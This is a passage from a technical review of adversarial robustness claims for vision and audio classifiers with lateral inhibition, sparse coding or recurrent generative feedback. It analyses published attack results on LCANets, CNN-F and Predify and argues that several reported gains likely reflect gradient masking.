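The LCA performs *sparse coding*, which describes an image as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, write the image as a vector $s$ and the dictionary as a matrix $\Phi$, whose columns $\Phi_k$ are the features. The code $a$ has one non-negative number per feature, and the best code minimises

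$$E(a) = \tfrac12\|s-\Phi a\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_k a_k .$$

The first term measures how badly the code rebuilds the image, and $\lambda$ is the price of activity. To find the code, each unit keeps an internal state $u_k$, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and produces an output $a_k$ once the state exceeds a threshold:

$$\tau\,\frac{du_k}{dt} = \Phi_k^{\top}s - u_k - \sum_{n\neq k}\big(\Phi_k^{\top}\Phi_n\big)\,a_n, \qquad a_k=\max(0,\,u_k-\lambda).$$

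The term $\Phi_k^{\top}s$ measures how well the unit's feature matches the image, and it drives the unit up. The term $-u_k$ makes the state decay. The sum is the lateral inhibition, through which each active unit pushes unit $k$ down in proportion to the overlap between their features. Silent units have no effect. *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) reports that Rozell and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2008 and proved that it converges to the best code.

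Software implementations approximate the differential equation with small time steps, which makes the LCA a recurrent network with lateral connections and a constant image as input. Its lateral weights follow directly from its features, as in Montobbio and colleagues' KerCNNs, but similar filters compete in the LCA, whereas they reinforce each other in a KerCNN. The features are learned without labels. After each image, every active unit shifts its feature towards the part of the image that the network's code failed to reconstruct.

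Once the activity has settled, the result has a simple form. If $A$ is the set of active units and every feature has length one, then

$$a_A = \big(\Phi_A^{\top}\Phi_A\big)^{-1}\big(\Phi_A^{\top}s-\lambda\mathbf 1\big).$$

As long as the same units stay active, the code is a linear function of the image plus a constant. If inference has settled, an attacker who knows the active set can therefore compute the exact gradient without unrolling any time steps. RobustBench excludes models that, like the LCA, solve an optimisation problem while classifying, so its leaderboard cannot be used to test the LCA.

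### Why the surfaces of equal response bend

Paiton and colleagues look at the surface formed in image space by all the images that produce the same response in one unit. For a feedforward unit with response $g(\Phi_k^{\top}s)$, adding a perturbation perpendicular to $\Phi_k$ does not change the response, so the surface is flat and perpendicular to the feature. Such a unit responds as strongly to its feature mixed with a lot of unrelated structure as it does to the feature alone.

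Two competing units are enough to bend the surface. Suppose that their features have an overlap of 0.6 and that $\lambda=0.1$. Describe an image by two numbers: $x$, the amount of feature 1 it contains, and $y$, the amount of the perpendicular pattern that turns feature 1 into feature 2. (Feature 2 is then the point $x=0.6$, $y=0.8$.) For images near feature 1 the two versions of unit 1 respond as follows:

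$$\text{feedforward: } a_1 = x-0.1, \qquad \text{LCA: } a_1 = x-0.75\,y-0.0625 \;\;\text{ for } y>0.05 .$$

In the LCA, unit 1's response falls as $y$ grows, because unit 2 becomes active and inhibits unit 1. Keeping the response constant takes more and more of feature 1, so the surface bends away from the origin. Below $y=0.05$, unit 2 is inactive and the surface is flat.

A gradient is always perpendicular to the surface of equal response, so the bend in the LCA unit's surface changes the direction of the attack. An attack that raises the feedforward unit's response adds a faint copy of feature 1 and leaves $y$ unchanged. An attack on the LCA unit increases $x$ and reduces $y$ at the same time, so it moves towards the axis of feature 1 and, once unit 2 stops responding, along it. Paiton and colleagues infer that the perturbations an attacker needs should look more like real features of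 the image and less like noise.

The steps of this argument have different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Feedforward units have flat surfaces | Proof |
| Lateral inhibition curves the surfaces | General argument, not a full proof |
| They curve away from the origin | Measurement in trained networks |
| A gradient attack on one unit runs perpendicular to them | Proof, for plain gradient steps |
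| The attack heads towards the unit's feature | Small worked models and one attack on a digit |
| A classifier on top is harder to fool | Experiment only |

For the second step, Paiton and colleagues observe that when a layer has more units than the image has pixels, every perturbation changes the feedforward input of at least one unit. This makes a curved surface likely but does not guarantee it, because one unit's response can stay constant while others change, as in the two-unit example when unit 2 is silent.

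For the third step, Paiton and colleagues picked 100 units from a network trained on patches of natural photographs and examined each in 600 planes through image space, with 900 images per plane. Half of the planes contained another unit's feature, and the other half used random directions. In nearly all the planes relevant to the data, the surfaces curved away from the origin, and they curved more in networks with more units per pixel. In a related test on 100,000 natural patches, fewer of them strongly excited an LCA unit than a linear unit with identical feedforward weights.

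The proof in the fourth step covers an attacker who moves along the gradient, but the usual $\ell_\infty$ attacks, FGSM and PGD, move along its sign. That direction is generally neither perpendicular to the surface nor a mixture of the network's features. So even if the geometry holds for every unit, the proof is less informative about an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 than about an attack under an $\ell_2$ budget.

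### The attack on digits and small photographs

Paiton and colleagues then tested whole classifiers on MNIST and on greyscale, cropped CIFAR-10 images. One network had an LCA layer, trained without labels, followed by a classifier of one or two layers. The control was a fully connected feedforward network with the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy. They calibrated the two networks so that a confidence of 90% meant the same in both, which few studies in this area do.

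The attack chose a random wrong class for each image and followed the gradient until the network assigned that class 90% confidence. It did not limit the size of the perturbation, so the result is the size of the change required, not a robust accuracy. Across 10,000 test images, the LCA network required a larger mean squared change to the image in all but one comparison between two-layer networks. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. On MNIST, the perturbations often resembled the target digit, as the geometric argument predicts. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues could not tell whether the perturbations were meaningful.

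Three features of this test limit what can be concluded from the distances. The attack minimises the classification loss rather than the size of the change, so it can overshoot. An attack that minimises the change, such as FAB, might find much closer adversarial examples in either network. The 90% confidence requirement also places the end point well beyond the boundary where the label first changes, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the LCA moves that boundary. A gradient through an LCA must also account for the whole settling process, and an attack using an approximate gradient would take a longer route to the same confidence.

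Paiton and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the theory and this result. Their analysis directly addresses only the direction of the perturbation, not its size, and they believe bent surfaces cause the result by forcing a longer route.

### A ring model of primary visual cortex

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about direction from a different model in *State-dependent filtering as a mechanism toward visual robustness*. They use a *ring model*, a standard simplification of V1 in which each neuron prefers one orientation and the neurons form a circle in order of preference. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons influence their neighbours with strengths that fall off with distance as a Gaussian.

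Near any given state, a ReLU network is linear, and the active neurons determine which linear function it is. Yan and colleagues therefore call the ring a state-dependent filter. When all neurons are active, the excitatory response to a ripple of frequency $\xi$ around the ring is the input multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\hat k_{EE}(\xi)+\hat k_{EI}(\xi)\,\hat k_{IE}(\xi)},$$

where $\hat k_{EE}$ is the strength of the excitatory connections at that frequency and $\hat k_{EI}\hat k_{IE}$ the strength of the loop through the inhibitory neurons. With 0.5 for excitation and 1.5 for the inhibitory loop, the ring halves the ripple. With 0.5 and 0.25, it amplifies the ripple by a third. Both strengths approach zero at high frequencies, which therefore pass through almost unchanged.

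No such simple formula applies when only some neurons are active, and Yan and colleagues used a singular value decomposition of the Jacobian to find the perturbations that the ring amplifies most. They then fed images to the ring through a bank of oriented filters and searched for the image perturbation of fixed size that most increased the excitatory response. This perturbation was a change in contrast, a small rotation or an elongation of the pattern, depending on the lateral connections. Gaussian noise of similar strength had much less effect.

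This is an optimised perturbation under a norm constraint, and Yan and colleagues compare it to an adversarial attack. But the ring assigns no labels, so the perturbation cannot cause a misclassification and there is no robust accuracy to measure. Their closing claim, that lateral connections give "remarkable resilience to atypical external disturbances, including adversarial inputs", is a hypothesis the study did not test.

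The comparison with noise does little to support it, because worst-case perturbations have more effect than random noise in ordinary feedforward networks too. The oriented filters partly explain why the perturbations look meaningful, since a pattern that no filter detects can't influence the ring. Even without lateral connections, the most effective perturbation was a clean change of contrast. Lateral connections changed which structured pattern the ring was most sensitive to.

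### From pasted patches to transferred attacks

Tests of trained classifiers with lateral inhibition range from random damage to full white-box attacks. At the weak end, *ConwayNet* (2026) tests an inhibition rule inspired by Conway's Game of Life on noise and on bright squares placed at random on MNIST digits. A 10×10 square changed 17.0% of correct predictions in a convolutional network with lateral inhibition and 21.3% in one without it. At least in small fully connected networks, the noise results depended on training time, because the plain network kept gaining robustness with further training and the inhibited one did not.

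Springer and colleagues tested a sparse coding model on adversarial images computed on a different network. Their model stacks several sparse coding layers with top-down feedback, so each layer's state also moves towards the layer above's reconstruction of it. The task was to decide whether a 64×64 photograph showed the actress Halle Berry. They ran an iterative FGSM attack on DenseNet121, a feedforward network, and gave the resulting images to the sparse coding model and four other feedforward networks. On 150 test images, the feedforward networks lost much of their accuracy, while the sparse coding model lost almost none.

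Besides lateral inhibition, differences in training could explain the result. All five feedforward networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they probably shared weaknesses that a model trained separately to reconstruct faces and names did not have. Springer and colleagues measured how far each network's internal representation moved under attack, and the sparse coding model's moved least (0.05 on their scale). But InceptionV3's moved by only 0.08, and its accuracy still fell substantially. A small change in a representation can lower accuracy if it is in a direction the classifier uses.

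Kim, Rego and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, added a model of the retina in front of a similar network. Simulated ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, fire noisy spikes for 128 milliseconds. A relay stage sums the spikes, and sparse coding layers with lateral inhibition and feedback encode the result. Kim and colleagues report that this model resists adversarial examples better than other defences, though none of its components was designed for that purpose.

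Kim and colleagues probably did not run an end-to-end attack on it, which would require a surrogate gradient for the spikes, averaging over the noise, and a derivative of the sparse coding stage. Two years later, *LCANets* (Teti, Kenyon and colleagues, 2022) described its attacks as the first with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network, and Kenyon was an author of both papers. In conference slides on the same work, Teti says that earlier attacks used little or no knowledge of the sparse coding layer. He includes Paiton and colleagues in that group, although they describe a gradient attack on the LCA network itself.

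### The full white-box attack

Teti and colleagues' LCANets are ordinary convolutional networks with an LCA layer at the front. The researchers tested LCANets on images and on video clips of human actions against a standard ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and VOneResNet-50, which has a noisy V1 model at its front.

LCANets did well under image corruptions. On UCF-101, a set of action videos, they were also competitive under a black-box attack that estimated gradients from the network's outputs alone, but they were not robust to white-box PGD. Teti and colleagues write that, contrary to earlier hypotheses, sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks".

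This negative result is more reliable than the positive ones above because it rests on attacks that succeeded. White-box PGD was also more effective than the query-based attack, as expected when gradients are usable.

Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) tested the same design on sound in *LCANets++*. They trained small networks to distinguish the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop" from a table of each recording's frequency content. The attacks perturbed that table, so their budgets are not comparable to pixel budgets. In one network, an LCA layer replaced the first of two convolutional layers, and in another, LCA layers replaced both.

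| Attack and budget | Plain network | One LCA layer | Two LCA layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 43.9% | 26.1% | 67.9% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 38.2% | 2.8% | 58.8% |
| FGSM, 0.016 | 19.6% | 12.3% | 41.8% |
| PGD, 0.016 | 14.7% | 0.5% | 58.5% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 41.4% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 56.7% |

Adding a single LCA layer made the network much easier to attack with PGD. At a budget of 0.01, the network with the LCA layer had 2.8% accuracy, compared with 38.2% for the plain network, even though the LCA network was more accurate on clean recordings.

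The results Dibbo and colleagues report look like gradient masking, although they conclude that two LCA layers solve the problem. From a budget of 0.016 onwards, the one-step attack lowers accuracy by at least 15 points more than the iterative one. Tripling the PGD budget from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers accuracy by only two points. Random guessing among three words would score about 33%, and a working attack should push accuracy well below that, as it did for the other two networks.

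Their black-box test can't rule out masking, because it did about as little damage as random noise. At its largest budget, 0.05, accuracy was 86.0% for the plain network, 88.0% with one LCA layer and 90.5% with two. Under Gaussian noise of the same nominal strength, accuracy was 85.6%, 88.3% and 90.0%.

A likely cause is the high threshold that Dibbo and colleagues used in the attack experiments to make the codes sparser. A silent unit passes no gradient, so an attacker cannot use the gradient to find which small changes would switch it on, and two such layers in sequence hide more of these changes than one layer does. Two simple checks would be to attack a copy of the network with lower thresholds and transfer the perturbations to the original, and to run the Square attack on the original.

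Teti and colleagues did find that the LCA layer helped when they adversarially trained the convolutional network behind it. Their slides show that, on CIFAR-10, this combination was significantly more robust to both attacks and corruptions than an adversarially trained network without the layer. This is weaker evidence than their negative result, because an attack with a poor gradient would produce the same apparent gain. Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network without the LCA layer would help to test the gain, much as transferred perturbations showed that the neural ODE on RobustBench was less robust than it had appeared.

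### Why the classifier stays vulnerable

The geometry can be right about every unit and still fail to protect the network, because it describes the direction of an attack and the attacker's success depends on distance. In the two-unit example, take an image with $x=1$ and $y=1$, which resembles feature 2 more than feature 1. The feedforward version of unit 1 responds with 0.90, and the inhibited version with 0.19. The smallest changes to the image, measured by $\ell_2$ length, that achieve three different goals are:

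| Attacker's goal for unit 1 | Feedforward | With lateral inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Raise its output to 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Raise its output by 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Silence it | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Lateral inhibition makes it much harder to drive the unit to a fixed high level, the case Paiton and colleagues illustrate. But the inhibited unit is more sensitive to small changes, because its gradient has length 1.25 instead of 1, and it is far easier to silence. An attacker can sometimes make a classifier fail by removing evidence for the correct class, without creating convincing evidence for another.

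The problem grows when a classifier compares similar features. Suppose two active units have an overlap of 0.9 and the classifier subtracts one response from the other. With feedforward units, the gradient of this difference has length $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}\approx0.45$. Once lateral inhibition settles, the gradient has length $\sqrt{2/(1-0.9)}\approx4.5$, which is ten times as long. Competition often silences one of two units this similar, but both stay active when their matches to the image, after subtracting $\lambda$, differ by less than about 10%. The perturbation that exploits this is the difference between the two features. Most of each feature cancels out, so the perturbation may be a faint pattern that resembles neither.

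Luther et al. (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, found this effect in practice. Small distortions of MNIST digits could change their sparse codes a great deal, and the researchers used a locally linear analysis to trace this sensitivity to combinations of active features that largely cancel. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its most similar training example, did worse on the sparse codes than on the original pixels.

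The factor of ten need not hold in trained networks, because a classifier on feedforward units could reach the same sensitivity by using larger weights. While the set of active units stays fixed, the LCA only applies a linear transformation and a constant shift to those units' feedforward responses, and a linear classifier can compensate for both. The weights learned in training therefore matter more than the tuning of individual units. Ordinary training does not discourage combinations of responses that nearly cancel if they separate the classes, but adversarial training penalises them directly. That may be why Teti and colleagues' LCA layer, which was not robust to white-box attack on its own, seemed to help against attacks once the network behind it had been adversarially trained.

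## Feedback networks attacked at the first pass and end to end

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte expected networks that use feedback for generative inference to resist adversarial perturbations. The most fully reported test of that idea is in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, where Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) attacked CNN-F in five ways.

### How CNN-F classifies an image

CNN-F starts like an ordinary convolutional network. Its first few layers turn the image into features $h$, and the remaining layers turn $h$ into one logit per class. The network then runs those remaining layers in reverse. Starting from the logits, transposed copies of the same weights produce $g$, the features that an image with these logits should have. CNN-F moves its features a little way towards the generated ones and classifies again:

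$$\hat h_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\hat h_t + \eta\, g_{t+1}, \qquad \hat h_0 = h.$$

The layers between $h$ and the logits mix in their own generated activity at the same rate $\eta$.

The image enters this loop only once, whereas a BLT network receives it at every time step. In the CIFAR-10 experiments $\eta$ was 0.1 and the loop ran twice, so the last classification starts from

$$\hat h_2 = 0.81\,h + 0.09\,g_1 + 0.10\,g_2 .$$

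A perturbation of $h$ therefore keeps 81% of its original strength. If the feedback removes the perturbation's effect, it must do so mostly by changing how the later layers process the perturbation.

It can do that through gates. After the first pass, CNN-F replaces each ReLU with a version whose behaviour depends on the sign of the feedback $g$ at that unit:

$$\sigma(f) = \begin{cases}\max(0,f) & \text{if } g\ge 0\\ \max(0,-f) & \text{if } g<0.\end{cases}$$

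Pooling changes in a similar way, taking the largest value in a region if the feedback is positive and the smallest if it is negative. The switch is abrupt, so a unit with $f=2$ outputs 2 when $g$ is 0.01 and 0 when $g$ is −0.01, while a unit with $f=-2$ outputs 0 and −2. As with other hard gates, an attacker's gradient does not reflect what would happen if the sign of $g$ flipped.

Huang and colleagues derive these gates from a generative model of images. They prove that a network with such gates computes the model's exact class probabilities, given the features and a set of hidden on-off variables $z$. The proof assumes that the generated features have constant length, all classes are equally likely, and a normalising constant is the same for every class.

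The theorem does not limit how sensitive the network is to an attacker. With $z$ fixed, the log odds between two classes $a$ and $b$ are

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid h,z)}{p(b\mid h,z)} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,(g_a-g_b)^{\top}h + \text{a term without } h,$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the features the model generates for each class and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its noise. This is a linear classifier. An adversary who can change every feature by $\epsilon$ shifts the log odds by $\epsilon\|g_a-g_b\|_1/\sigma^2$, and many tiny differences between $g_a$ and $g_b$ add up as they do in any other network. Training CNN-F to reconstruct its features may push the generated classes apart in coarser ways, which would help, but that is a matter for experiment.

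There is also a question of whether the loop can correct a mistake at all, because the feedback starts from the wrong answer. In the simplest case, $h$ feeds directly into two classes whose weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ have the same length, and the generated features are $g=v_1w_1+v_2w_2$, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ the logits. One round of blending then changes the margin to

$$v_1'-v_2' = \big[\,1-\eta+\eta\,(\|w_1\|^2-w_1^{\top}w_2)\,\big]\,(v_1-v_2).$$

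The bracket is always positive, so the margin can change in size but not in sign, and an image that the first pass misclassifies stays misclassified. With more classes and hidden layers, the loop can reverse a decision. Much of that ability probably comes from the gates, which also block the attacker's gradient.

### Five attacks on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used a fairly small network, a WideResNet with 40 layers and a width factor of 2. The feedback reached down to the fifth residual block (a pair of convolutions with a skip connection around them). The ten or so convolutions below that point are purely feedforward, and an attacker can exploit them exactly as in a plain network.

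Both the plain network and CNN-F were trained adversarially. CNN-F's training images came from seven steps of PGD on its first pass only. Its loss also had two terms that ordinary adversarial training lacks, one for clean images and one that encouraged the network to generate clean features from a perturbed image. The table gives accuracy at 8/255, averaged over three training runs. CNN-F's prediction can use the logits of its last iteration or the average over all iterations.

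| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, last output | CNN-F, averaged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD end to end | (same attack) | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA end to end | (same attack) | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transfer from the plain network | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |

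Under first-pass PGD, CNN-F is 6.6 points more accurate than the plain network. CNN-F's results vary by about 1.3 points between training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the attacks on the two networks were not equally strong. PGD uses the plain network's exact gradient, because the first pass is the whole network, while the first-pass attack on CNN-F ignores the feedback loop. CNN-F was also trained against this attack.

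The end-to-end attack does slightly worse than the first-pass attack on the last output and 6.3 points worse on the averaged one, even though it targets the output that determines the score. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. The gates have no usable derivative, so the attack has to approximate one, and the unrolled network is several times deeper than the plain one.

The gates are a more likely cause than depth. Two rounds of the loop bring the longest path to roughly 150 layers, about as deep as the ResNet-152 that Zoran and colleagues attacked without difficulty, and CNN-F also has skip connections in both directions. BPDA is designed for operations like these gates, but its success depends on which approximation is used in the backward pass, and Huang and colleagues do not describe trying several.

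The SPSA results also suggest that the gradient through CNN-F is poor. SPSA, which needs no gradient, leaves the plain network with 24 points more accuracy than PGD does. Against CNN-F's last output, it leaves only two points more than end-to-end PGD. SPSA can detect the effect of a gate that flips between the two images it compares.

If an exact-gradient attack lowered CNN-F's accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA does, as it did on the plain network, CNN-F's accuracy would be about 27%, far below the plain network's. This figure is only illustrative because the gap may differ between networks. For example, SPSA may suit CNN-F's loss surface better than the plain network's.

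SPSA on the deployed output is the only attack in the table that works the same way on both networks. Under it, CNN-F is less robust than the plain network, by 15 points on the last output and 8 on the averaged output. But under SPSA on the first pass, CNN-F is two points more robust. The extra iterations seem to add a weakness that first-pass attacks don't exploit.

### Which layers the loop includes

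An experiment in the paper's appendix changes how far down the feedback reaches. Extending it to the third block instead of the fifth puts more layers, and so more gates, inside the loop. These are the results for the averaged output:

| Feedback reaches | First-pass PGD | End-to-end PGD | End-to-end SPSA | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 | 48.72% | 55.02% | 58.83% | 67.09% |
| Block 4 | 47.03% | 63.59% | 65.63% | 65.92% |
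| Block 3 | 45.61% | 67.44% | 70.15% | 64.85% |

Each extension of the feedback loop makes the network look more robust under the end-to-end attack and less robust under the first-pass attack. At block 3, the two PGD accuracies differ by 22 points. Both attacks perturb the same images within the same budget and are scored on the same final output, so the lower accuracy is the better estimate of robustness. The higher one, 67.44%, reflects a failure of the attack, since perturbations computed on a different network, without access to CNN-F's weights, reduced accuracy further.

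End-to-end SPSA weakens along with end-to-end PGD in these networks, so it isn't a reliable check on the gradient. At block 3, it left 70.15% of images correctly classified, although first-pass PGD had already found adversarial examples for well over a third of those images.

A second experiment increases the weight of clean images in the training loss from 0.05 to 0.5. Clean accuracy on the last output rises from 78.68% to 82.14%. Accuracy under first-pass PGD falls from 48.90% to 45.98%, while accuracy under end-to-end PGD rises from 49.35% to 59.16%. At an intermediate weight of 0.1, the standard deviation across the three training runs is 9.2 points for end-to-end PGD accuracy and 1.7 points for first-pass PGD accuracy. The larger spread would be expected if the quality of an approximated gradient depended on where training happened to end, but it would be strange for a real property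 of the design.

Huang and colleagues reason that an attacker who can't see the intermediate outputs can only attack end to end, so a designer who expects such an attacker may prefer the settings with the higher end-to-end accuracy. It is hard to think of a real attacker in this position, because anyone who can backpropagate through the loop has the weights and can use them to compute the first pass. Someone without the weights can't run end-to-end PGD and would use queries or a substitute network. Choosing settings by end-to-end accuracy would in practice select networks whose gradients are hard to use.

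### Reporting the lowest figure

Huang and colleagues rightly do not base their main claim on the end-to-end attack, which they note is the weaker one. They run SPSA and transfer attacks to look for obfuscated gradients, report each network's lowest accuracy in a separate column, and publish the appendix results that expose the problem. In every variant they report, this lowest accuracy is 2.3 to 6.6 points above the plain network's 42.31%. The main comparison uses the most favourable settings, which may inflate the gain a little if they were chosen using the same test images.

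The lowest-figure column reports the lowest average accuracy over all test images, whereas AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if it survives every attack. For CNN-F's last output, accuracy is 48.90% under first-pass PGD and 49.35% under end-to-end PGD. Accuracy under both together would be below 48.90% unless the end-to-end attack broke none of the images that survived the first-pass attack, which seems unlikely because the two attacks follow different gradients.

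The other attacks would need to break 13.5% of the images that survive first-pass PGD to cancel the whole advantage over the plain network. The plain network would lose fewer images from the same change in scoring, because it has only one gradient to attack and SPSA is much weaker than PGD on it.

Even the unadjusted figure of 48.90% is modest. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 on RobustBench scores higher, even under AutoAttack, and also has higher clean accuracy. This shows that feedforward networks can already match CNN-F's result, but not that feedback is useless, because CNN-F's backbone is probably too small for a fair comparison.

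On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, the margin is narrower. With a budget of 0.1 and one iteration of the loop, the lowest accuracy was 78.34% for CNN-F's last output and 79.55% for its averaged output, compared with 77.09% for the plain network. This gain of one to two and a half points is about what adversarially trained networks lose when AutoAttack replaces PGD, as in Reznik and colleagues' tests. SPSA left every network within three points of its clean accuracy, so it provides no check here. End-to-end PGD was slightly stronger than first-pass PGD on the last output, the only such case among the CNN-F results. That fits the explanation based on gates, which have the least opportunity to interfere when the loop runs only once.

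Huang and colleagues also trained a small CNN-F on clean Fashion-MNIST images only. It was more robust than its plain counterpart under 40 steps of PGD, and networks trained with more feedback iterations did better. A network trained with five iterations classified perturbed images more accurately with each iteration it ran at test time. They conclude that recurrent feedback is crucial for recognising challenging images.

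These tests used the first-pass attack, which the researchers had found to be stronger than the end-to-end attack. It targets the output of iteration zero, so later outputs face only a transferred version. Accuracy would therefore rise over iterations in almost any network whose later answers differ from its first, whether or not the feedback restores anything. A fair accuracy curve would require attacking each iteration's output separately and, for each image, counting the worst result at that iteration across all the attacks.

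They support their explanation with pictures of the feedback moving a perturbed image back across a decision boundary towards the original. The plane in those pictures follows the image's two largest principal components, which are directions of large, natural variation, but an attacker's perturbation usually lies in other directions. The pictures do show that CNN-F can undo blur and additive noise.

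The NeurIPS referees debated the comparison with brain recordings in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020). According to the meta-review, three referees supported acceptance and one leaned against it. The original comparison appeared flawed, and correcting it changed the results qualitatively. The meta-review described CNN-F as unconvincing as a general model of object recognition and suggested that it might work better as a narrower method for adversarial robustness. Much of the paper's case therefore depends on the attack results.

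### Feedback added to a pretrained network

CNN-F trains its forward and feedback weights together. In *Predify*, Bhavin Choksi, Rufin VanRullen and colleagues in Toulouse instead froze the weights of two networks pretrained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and added feedback layers. They trained the new layers only to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above, using clean images without labels. The augmented network is therefore identical to the standard one before the first update, which makes it a cleaner test of feedback than CNN-F.

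The updates follow *predictive coding*, a theory in which each brain area predicts the activity of the area below and uses the errors to correct itself. If $F_n$ is the forward computation of layer $n$, $e_n$ its activity, $d_n$ the prediction it receives from above, and $\varepsilon_{n-1}$ the error in its own prediction of the layer below, then

$$e_n \leftarrow \beta\,F_n(e_{n-1}) + \lambda\, d_n + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n - \alpha\,\nabla\varepsilon_{n-1}.$$

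The four terms are the forward drive, the prediction from above, a memory of the previous state, and a correction that moves the activity toward lower error. The image stays on the input throughout.

The adversarial tests used $\beta = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. Ignoring the correction term, the first layer settles at $e_1 = 0.89\,F_1(x) + 0.11\,d_1$. Nearly nine tenths of its activity is the forward response to the perturbed image, so a large gain in robustness would be surprising.

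The measured effect on noise was correspondingly small. The Toulouse group describes the updates as projecting noisy images towards the images that the network has learned. After 15 updates, VGG16's reconstruction of images with moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.5) was 6% closer to the clean image than before, and EfficientNetB0's was less than 1% closer. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Noise level | VGG16, before | VGG16, after 15 updates | EfficientNetB0, before | EfficientNetB0, after 15 updates |
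|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 1.0 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

For the adversarial tests, the group selected 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly at every time step, so differences in clean accuracy can't affect the comparison between time steps. They then ran targeted attacks, using the same wrong class for each image at every time step. The attacks were BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps; PGD from a random starting point; and, for EfficientNetB0 on 100 images, HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted label. The success rate fell over the time steps on average, with reversals at some budgets.

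The paper plots attack success against the perturbation budget. The curves shift slightly to the right as the updates proceed, so an attacker needs a slightly larger perturbation to reach the same success rate. The main plot uses budgets near the steepest part of each curve, where a small shift produces the largest difference in success rate. The group concludes that the networks "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses" and attributes this to not having used adversarial training. The abstract of the workshop version by Choksi et al. (2020), *Brain-Inspired Predictive Coding Dynamics Improve the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, claims improved robustness against "a suite of adversarial attacks" without this qualification.

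It is unclear whether the gradient attacks in *Predify* differentiated through every update. They could have missed part of the gradient in two ways. First, backpropagation may have stopped before reaching the early time steps. Second, the update rule itself contains a gradient, $\nabla\varepsilon_{n-1}$, and differentiating through it requires second derivatives. PyTorch, which the group's code uses, treats this inner gradient as a constant by default, which would block gradients through the correction term at every step.

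HopSkipJump doesn't use gradients, so a missing gradient term can't explain the improvement under that attack. This is the best evidence that part of the effect is real. But it comes from 100 images, so each image counts for one percentage point, and label-only attacks need many queries to approach the strength of PGD. In any case, the 89% calculation predicts a small real effect.

Choosing the feedback strength is another difficulty. *Predify* reports on related experiments in *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021), in which adding feedback to ResNets always made them more robust to noise if the researchers tuned the update weights separately for each type of noise. A single setting that worked for every type was hard to find. Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues found in *On the role of feedback in image recognition* that networks rely more on top-down predictions as noise increases,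 especially in the lower layers of deep networks. Both results describe a network adapting to a known disturbance. An attacker chooses the perturbation after the designer has fixed the settings, and may choose one for which those settings work badly.

### Predictive coding in other networks

The appendix of *Predify* also describes a rare case in which one group re-ran another's predictive-coding network, although only for clean accuracy. Wen and colleagues had reported in 2018 that recurrent cycles raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 60% to more than 70%. The Toulouse group ran Wen's code and found that minor changes to the learning-rate schedule raised the feedforward baseline to 70%. Adding a normalisation layer raised it to an average of 72% over six runs, level with the recurrent network, which the same layer did not help. Nearly all of recurrence's reported advantage came from a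 poorly tuned baseline. Adversarial comparisons can have the same problem, and adversarial training has more settings to tune.

They also found that Wen and colleagues' network classified at chance level in its early time steps and became accurate only in the last few. A first-pass attack on such a network would follow the gradient of a classifier that hasn't learned anything, so the network would look very robust. First-pass attacks work on CNN-F because its training applies the classification loss at every iteration, which makes even its first output accurate. The usefulness of a first-pass attack therefore depends on the training loss, and a result from one feedback network is weak evidence about another.

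Some defences keep the feedforward classifier and attach a separate predictive-coding network to it. Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *How Predictive Coding Rescues Feed-Forward Networks on Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on MNIST with a fully connected classifier and a convolutional one. The perturbations were generated to attack the classifiers, not the combined system, so like a first-pass attack they did not account for the correction that follows. The use of MNIST is another reason for caution, because its digits are almost black and white and a generative model can restore them far more easily than photographs.

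Alternatively, feedback may help during training and be unnecessary afterwards. Siming Yan, Tai Sing Lee and colleagues argued in a 2019 preprint that recurrent feedback improves a network's feedforward representations. If that explains CNN-F's gain, deleting the loop after training would keep the benefit and leave an ordinary feedforward network with an exact gradient. Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results can't settle this because they cover only the last or the averaged output. Attacking and scoring the first pass alone would take a few lines of code.

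### Attacks that nobody has run

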